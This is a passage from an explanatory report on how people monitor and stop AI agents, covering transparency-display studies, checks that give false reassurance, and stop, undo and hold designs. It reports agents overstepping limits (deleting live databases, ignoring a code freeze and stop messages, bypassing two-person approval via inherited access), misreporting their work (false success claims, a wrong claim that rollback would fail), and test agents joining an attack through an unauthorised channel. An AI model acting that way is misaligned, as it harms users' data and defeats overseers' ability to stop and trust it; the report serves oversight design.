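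The review also covers a study of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a group of soldiers. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while tracking the robot on a small display, much like someone doing their own work while an agent runs. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's situation and goals, the second added the main reason for its actions, the third added predictions such as when it would arrive, and the fourth added information about uncertainty.

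Adding predictions helped people foresee what would happen to the robot. People also understood the robot's reasons better than they did with the display that showed reasons without predictions. The benefit was modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasoning. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

Adding information about uncertainty to the robot display brought no further benefit. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that it did not increase trust further, although a well-informed person may have good reason not to trust an uncertain agent more. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another display for managing unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable, while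 operators' performance improved. A product team that tested only whether people liked the display might therefore remove information that helped them.

These experiments suggest that displaying an agent's reasons can help when the person has information that reveals the mistake. Mercado's agent went wrong because of outside information, which an operator who had it could compare with the plan. Similarly, the inbox owner could spot a mistake if the display showed that the agent treats all bulk mail as newsletters, because she knows that the school uses a bulk-mail service. Displaying reasons is less likely to help when the reasons are sensible but the agent then misreads a price or skips half a page.

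### Errors inside a long trace

Studies of web agents contain many mistakes of that second kind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The first drew on the sessions described earlier, in which people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. They could see a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and a series of screenshots.

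With all this available, the person and the agent together still got the aquarium price wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts, the recipe list wrong in 5 of 10, and the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment.

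Nine of the 12 people complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. But shortening the trace would not have exposed the most common recipe mistake, the agent's failure to scroll down to the appetizers, because a trace lists only the actions the agent took.

### Summarising the steps or checking the result

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to annotated screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to the evidence. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. People then judged whether finished answers were right.

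| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took longest. Each kind of summary had its own three questions, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. People's written explanations of their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as participants in He's experiment trusted neat plans. A flowchart can show that the agent searched for reviews, compared them and chose a hike without showing that it misread one.

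People also struggled when the summary was separated from the agent's process. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citation summary. So for the third study, the team put the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked them to it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

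Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with an ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The team reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The difference is 41 seconds and the spread was about 62, so

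41 ÷ 62 ≈ 0.66

The exact figures and the correction give an effect size of −0.65, where the minus sign means that people took less time. The plausible range runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true saving could be large or nothing. Over all the answers, people were only about 12 seconds faster (*g* = −0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, a small gain (*g* = 0.18) that came from people wrongly rejecting fewer right answers. They rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. The published percentages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

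The new display had a larger effect on confidence. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display, an effect size (*g*) of 0.85. People who caught an error with the new display were less confident, averaging 4.2. There were only 11 missed errors with each display, and the plausible range for the effect starts just above zero. But if the effect is real, it's a serious problem for oversight, because people who are confident that they haven't missed anything have little reason to check again.

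The researchers suspect that participants relied on check marks that could be wrong. The researchers had filled in the new display by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark beside it. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. With less time or less at stake, they might have relied on the check marks even more.

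The list of assumptions was more promising. In one task, the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when other breeds were possible, and a participant was glad to learn this without reading the trace. Some participants disagreed with the listed assumptions and wanted to change them. Because the runs had already finished, the study can't show whether people would have changed the assumptions in time to affect the result.

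### When the checks pass

A passing software test can give false reassurance, just as a green check mark can. *Looks Fine to Me* describes an experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that the built-in checks did not detect. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

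Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, where a comment pointed to the fault, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than trust the checks, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent to review it. But they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's version of a program that adds up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

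More detail on the screen would not necessarily have helped people who didn't know what to look for. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

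A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this result as suggestive.

In this experiment, "All checks passed" was true, but people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. A better status line would show what the checks covered, for example "Checks passed. None of them included a refund." The researchers recommend something similar but did not test it. The extra sentence would help only if the software could identify which requirements the checks had left out.

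### Text on one side, screen on the other

Someone watching a web agent often has to follow a column of text and a moving browser at once. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), using 16 mock websites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings that showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in the other. They could pause the video, or skip ahead to signal that they disagreed.

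Supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. (Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, which seems to include the four ties.) For settings that were harmful by default, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Where a site misleadingly implied that the user had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

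Some of the gain probably came from Operator, which the team chose because it avoided the most manipulations when working alone. Participants also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, so they sometimes avoided a manipulation they had not noticed. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. Several looked only at the item the agent selected and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

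These reports suggest that watching the agent can take attention away from the website, where the manipulation is. The experiment didn't include a version with everything in one place, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the two panels. Tang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, putting highlights on the page itself, with a compact timeline and easy controls.

It is also unclear how long a reasoning trace can be before people stop using it. Participants in the Microsoft and dark-pattern studies complained about traces, as did most people interviewed for Sidecar, but none of these studies varied the length while keeping the content the same. A long trace may be useless because the warning is on line 300 or because it doesn't contain a warning.

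### The agent's account and what it did

Even a short trace that people read carefully can mislead them if it is wrong. In the pizza task, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The same problem appears in the activity list that showed "click July 4th" beside a screenshot of July 9, and in the 679 Reddit complaints about false reports.

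A language model generates the agent's account of its work, and nothing guarantees that this account matches the contents of the shopping cart. The model may send the right command and report success without checking that it worked. It may also describe its action correctly but give a reason that played no part in producing it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites several earlier papers which found that models' explanations may not be faithful. Tang and colleagues had to ask Operator for its reasons after each task because it didn't show them by default, and they warn that these reasons could be rationalisations.

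A false statement about an action is easier to deal with than a false reason, because software can check what the agent did. For example, after the agent clicks "Add to cart", the software can read the number of items from the cart itself and display it. A log of the click isn't enough, because it can be accurate even if the click had no effect.

An agent's reasons can be worth showing even though a record of its clicks can't confirm them. In Tang's tests without human supervisors, two agents noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Someone who read this could have unticked the box. It makes sense to keep the agent's explanations available, labeled as its own account, and to base statements about what has happened on recorded results.

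Records also leave out what the agent did not do or could not find, as with the unread appetizers. The specification summary in the second Microsoft study partly addressed this. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, whereas the other two summaries suggested "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". For the third study, the team added the yellow question mark to distinguish what the agent had not found from what the evidence contradicted.

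### A raw log and a four-line status

Suppose the inbox agent produces this log during its cleanup. The example is invented, and the lines marked "note" are the agent's own comments.

```
09:14:02  search  bulk mail -> 412 messages
09:14:05  note    Most of these look promotional. Grouping by sender.
09:14:09  group   by sending service -> 61 groups
09:14:12  note    Group 17 is regular bulk mail, so probably newsletters.
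09:14:15  move    group 17 to trash (38) -> 36 moved, 2 errors
09:14:17  note    Removed 38 newsletters.
09:14:21  count   trash -> 1,204 messages
09:14:24  note    Emptying the trash will finish the cleanup.
```

At this rate, a 20-minute cleanup would produce nearly 400 lines. The school letters are in group 17, but the school's name doesn't appear here. The agent's comment at 09:14:17 is also wrong, because the mail server had just reported moving 36 messages, not 38.

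A layered display would show the owner a short status first and let her open the details behind each line:

| Line | What the owner sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Moved 36 bulk messages to the trash; 2 failed. | The mail server's reply |
| Next | Empty the trash. | The next command in the queue |
| Irreversible | Emptying the trash deletes 1,204 messages for good. On hold. | A fixed rule for this command, and the server's count |
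| Needs you | 14 in the trash are from Hillside School, which you have written to. Keep them? | Sender names and the owner's sent mail |

The status contains about 40 words, which take 10 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. It leaves out the agent's reasons, which is acceptable under the Army model when time is short. Clicking on "Now" would open a list of the 36 messages with their senders and subjects, and one more click would open the raw log. The log is worth keeping within reach because every participant in the third Microsoft study used the text trace at some point. Each line would stay in the same place on the screen, as in the final version of Sidecar.

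Researchers have tested some of these ideas separately, mostly in other settings:

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Current action and goal | Every version of the military robot display included them, so that experiment can't show their separate effect |
| Next step and predicted outcome | Predictions helped people understand and anticipate a simulated robot; whether they help people stop a software agent is untested |
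| Separate line for irreversible actions | Untested |
| Marker for tasks that need the person | Most of Magentic-UI's 12 users understood its red dot, but it confused two |
| Short overview linked to the full trace | Twelve people may have found errors faster in finished work, but they found no more of them |
| Facts taken from recorded results instead of the agent's account | Not compared in any of these user studies |
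| All four lines together | Untested |

The "Needs you" line is the most useful one, but also the most likely to miss something. The school appears there only because the software looks for senders the owner has written to. If she had never replied to the school, its letters would be among the 1,204 messages, and a tidy status might make her more confident that nothing was wrong. The hold on emptying the trash would still give her time to look. The display could also warn her that nobody has checked the other messages, which would be more accurate than a green check mark, though less reassuring.

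## Why do attempts to stop an agent fail, and what makes them succeed?

Even when the agent's status is clear, the inbox owner needs a stop control that reaches the agent and actions that she can still prevent or reverse. In many publicly recorded agent failures, people had neither.

### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues started with two public databases that together hold 3,754 records of AI systems causing harm or controversy. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had failed, or the failure didn't involve how people and the agent interacted.

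They sorted the remaining 695 into 12 kinds of failure. They also coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, or high autonomy, where the agent took the lead between points of involvement. Five of the kinds concern seeing, stopping or reversing what an agent does:

| Kind of failure | The user's problem | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
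|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | Can see the problem, but too late to prevent the effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Tries to stop it or bring in a person, but doesn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
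| No effective repair | Can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can involve several kinds of failure, so adding up the rows would count some incidents more than once.

Two of the researchers coded 139 of the incidents separately to see how well they agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

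Agreement was good. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. The correction matters for rare categories. About 6% of incidents involved a failed intervention, so two people who each applied that label to a random 6% would agree on about 89% of cases. Even 97% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.73. A sample of 139 would contain roughly eight such incidents, so one or two disagreements could change kappa noticeably.

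The counts don't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail. That would require knowing the total number of attempts, including successful ones. Journalists report a deleted database, but hardly ever a deletion that somebody cancelled in time, and companies seldom publicise failures they catch internally.

The search also missed some cases. In a random sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 met the researchers' criteria. At that rate, it missed about 230 relevant incidents across the two databases and found roughly three-quarters of the total. The missed cases in the sample fitted the existing categories, but they could change the proportions.

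We would expect the difference between 54 and 6 for untimely intervention if agents act between the moments when people are involved. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so newer products and changes in news coverage may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts. The databases also don't record whether a checkpoint existed or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, though some of that detail is available for individual cases.

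### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

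The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Railway's system did not require confirmation, so the time to intervene ran out before anyone had really begun to react. Someone watching the screen would have had only seconds to realise that the volume contained live data. A stop button in Cursor would have been useless once Railway had accepted the request, because the deletion was then running on another company's computers.

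When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion request and the token's permissions are better evidence of what went wrong than this explanation, which Crane calls a confession.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records and calendars. The rental firms had to open that Saturday without three months of records. Railway later recovered the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

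### Stop messages that didn't stop the agent

Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her home computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a shorter version to make room. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

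Willison described a screenshot that Yue posted, in which she asked from her phone at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on it, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

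Wang and colleagues report that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails, but some may have been recoverable, because one command in the screenshot mentions putting emails in the trash.

Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act within about a minute. Her attempt failed at the last stage of the time condition, because none of her messages took effect. A better display or an earlier alert might have saved some emails, but she would still have had no working stop control on her phone.

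Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that recognised more ways of saying stop. It treated "stop openclaw" as a command even when exclamation marks followed it, and it also accepted the exact words "do not do that" as a command. The release notes don't mention Yue, but these phrases match two of her messages. The earlier software had probably passed her words to the agent as ordinary conversation.

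The new version still required the stop phrase to be the whole message. This keeps a sentence such as "Remind me to stop at the shop" from halting the agent, but "Stop, those are from the school" might not halt it either. A dedicated button avoids the problem because nobody has to guess the right words in a hurry.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the project.

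Lemkin had made his decision before the deletion, so he wasn't too slow. The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no mechanism to enforce it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the test version of the app used the same database as the live one.

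The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway, but if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could still restore. A product should therefore show available backups in its own interface and not rely on the agent to describe them.

Replit's chief executive soon announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest of the three protections, because an agent that ignores an instruction still can't access the live data.

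### What a stop control has to do

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A stop should act directly on the harness, without the model having to interpret it first. The harness can then refuse further actions whatever the model writes next. The stop also needs a route to the harness separate from the chat, so that it gets through when the chat is busy.

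In many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, people regained control only by going outside the interface they used to give instructions. A German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m., and he couldn't turn it off from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. Unplugging works for a speaker, but an agent may have work running on several companies' servers, which unplugging one device wouldn't stop.

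An organisation can block new actions there too by withdrawing the agent's access to each service. This is easier if the agent has its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it, as one security specialist recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Otherwise, cutting off the agent may also lock out the person trying to repair the damage. The specialist also recommends credentials that expire, which limit how long an agent can continue if nobody is there to stop it, although it can still do a great deal of harm before then.

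Next, the product has to deal with actions the agent has already sent. Some will have finished, while others may still be waiting. The hardest to handle are those that have had no reply, because the other system may or may not have carried them out. The product should mark these as unknown and check with the other system before anyone tries again, since repeating a payment could pay the supplier twice.

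An agent may also have started sub-agents. In OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the `/stop` command stops these along with the current run, clears waiting messages and tells the user how many sub-agents it stopped.

Testing agents one at a time may not show whether a group of them can be stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are inactive. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, meant to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products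 behave this way, but it shows why a drill should include the whole group.

Finally, the person needs to know what the agent had completed. After a stop, the inbox owner might see:

| Status | Action |
|---|---|
| Done | Moved 36 messages to the trash. You can restore them. |
| Done | Declined one invitation. The organiser has the reply. |
| Unknown | Unsubscribing from Hillside School's list. No answer from the server yet. |
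| Not started | Emptying the trash. |
| Other agents | One sub-agent stopped. |

The software should build this list from the servers' replies. The list shows her that she needs to restore the school letters and find out whether she is still on the mailing list.

Someone also has to be responsible for stopping the agent, and in a company it may not be obvious who. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most serious monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike a veto countdown, this makes stopping the default when nobody can give a clear answer, though 30 minutes would still have been far too long for PocketOS.

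### Pause, redirect, cancel and undo

Products use the word "stop" for several different controls:

| Control | Steps not yet started | Step in progress | Finished steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Wait until the person resumes | Halts or finishes, depending on the product | Stay as they are |
| Redirect | Change to fit the new instruction | Usually finishes | Stay as they are |
| Cancel | Never run | Halts if it still can | Stay as they are |
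| Undo | Unaffected | Unaffected | Go back to their earlier state, where possible |

Redirecting an agent is convenient for small corrections but unreliable in an emergency. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a redirecting message does not interrupt a tool call already under way. By default, the message goes into the current run if the run can accept it and otherwise waits until the run finishes. Someone who wants to prevent a deletion should therefore pause the agent before explaining what to change.

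Cancelling can also leave a job half done. If an agent rebooking a trip has already given up the old seat, stopping it before it buys the new one leaves the traveller without a flight. It may then be better to let the agent finish, and the stop screen should show the user both options.

Undoing an action is a new action, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. In another case, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's temporary files. It had used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

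An undo button can't reverse an action that destroyed the earlier state. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to make reversal possible before the agent acts, by limiting the agent to operations that preserve that state.

### Ways to lengthen the window

The simplest way to give people more time is to let the agent prepare an action without carrying it out. If the agent saves a reply as a draft, the owner can read it whenever she likes. Staging does the same for a group of changes. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's customers can collect changes to a project without putting them into effect, see how they differ from the current version, discard some and apply the rest.

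An email product can also hold a message for a while after someone presses "send", which gives the owner time to cancel it. If she might be away, a draft is safer.

A delay doesn't help if the agent can use a route without it. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion they made in its dashboard. But PocketOS's agent used the API, the interface for other software, where deletions took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour window for the API. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so that window would have left ample time to reverse it.

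Crane wanted more than a delay, and called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The objection is that companies also use the API for automated scripts, which rely on it to act on any authorised request. A delay lets those scripts keep running without a person present, but customers might still lose access to the service until someone reversed the deletion. Requiring both a confirmation and a delay seems reasonable for a live database, since few companies delete one often.

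Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Snapshots, which are saved copies of an earlier state, help with the second part. They have to be stored where the agent's command can't reach them, and they restore only what existed when the system made them. PocketOS's three-month-old backup kept the business running but lacked every reservation made in those three months. Snapshots also can't recall a sent email or a payment.

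Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of actions that people need time to stop, though it doesn't give them more time to stop the rest. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the website didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Either way, a token that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted the live database.

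Permissions can also pass from a person to an agent unintentionally. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, according to Wang and colleagues. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

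### Following one payment

Stopping an agent is different from stopping what it has set in motion. In a hypothetical case, an agent pays a supplier's €2,400 invoice but takes the account number from a fraudulent email. The company holds outgoing payments for two hours before sending them to the bank.

| Time | Where the payment is | Effect of stopping only the agent | How to stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
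| 14:00 | Draft in the accounting program | It stays a draft | Delete the draft |
| 14:05 to 16:05 | The company's payment queue | None | Cancel it in the queue |
| 16:05 to 17:00 | The bank, awaiting processing | None | Ask the bank, which may or may not manage it |
| After 17:00 | The fraudster's account | None | Too late; the company can only try to get the money back |

The company can reliably cancel the payment until shortly before 16:05. If the queue takes a minute to process a cancellation, the last safe moment is 16:04. After that, the outcome depends on the bank, and from 17:00 cancellation no longer works.

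Suppose the owner becomes suspicious at 15:30 and clicks "Stop agent". The screen changes to "Stopped", and she goes back to her other work. At 16:05 the queue sends the payment anyway, because it is a separate program with a valid instruction. Gulf News makes the same point about a hypothetical payment and warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over. A better design would freeze everything the agent has placed in the queue and let her choose which payments to release.

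The length of the hold matters only in relation to how often someone looks at the queue. If the owner checks it at regular intervals of *I* minutes and needs *r* minutes to examine and cancel a payment, then for a payment that enters the queue at a random time,

chance of looking in time = (*H* − *r*) ÷ *I*

where *H* is the length of the hold in minutes. If the result is more than 1, she will always look in time. With *r* set at 10 minutes:

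| Hold | She checks every hour | She checks every four hours | She checks once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100% | 46% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 96% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A two-hour hold is therefore nearly useless to someone who checks once a day, unless the product also notifies her. These percentages cover only whether she looks in time, not whether she spots a mistake. A wrong account number looks much like a right one, so the queue should show that the company has never paid this account before.

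Holding every payment for a day would annoy suppliers and make some payments late. The company could apply the long hold only to first payments to a new account and release the rest sooner. Whoever restarts the agent also needs to check the bank beforehand, because the agent may see an invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again while the first payment is on its way.

### What laws and official guidance require

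When the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

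The reference to a safe state helps because it rules out a stop that leaves a job dangerously half done. But the article doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work. It also applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary inbox agent.

According to Gulf News, guidance published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 says that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough to stop it, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models. The guidance also advises organisations to give agents only the access their tasks need, use several layers of protection, and watch for attempts to gain wider access. Narrower access would have helped PocketOS most, because cutting the connection after the request had gone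 out would have saved nothing.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts for recommendations that include emergency shutoffs and independent tests of whether the shutoffs work.

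The two bills address a different problem from Yue's. She needed to stop one task on one computer, while halting a whole model could interrupt essential services for everyone who relies on it. A provider's switch also wouldn't automatically reach copies of the model that other organisations run themselves. Neither a national law nor a provider's switch would cancel a payment that an agent has already placed in a company's queue.
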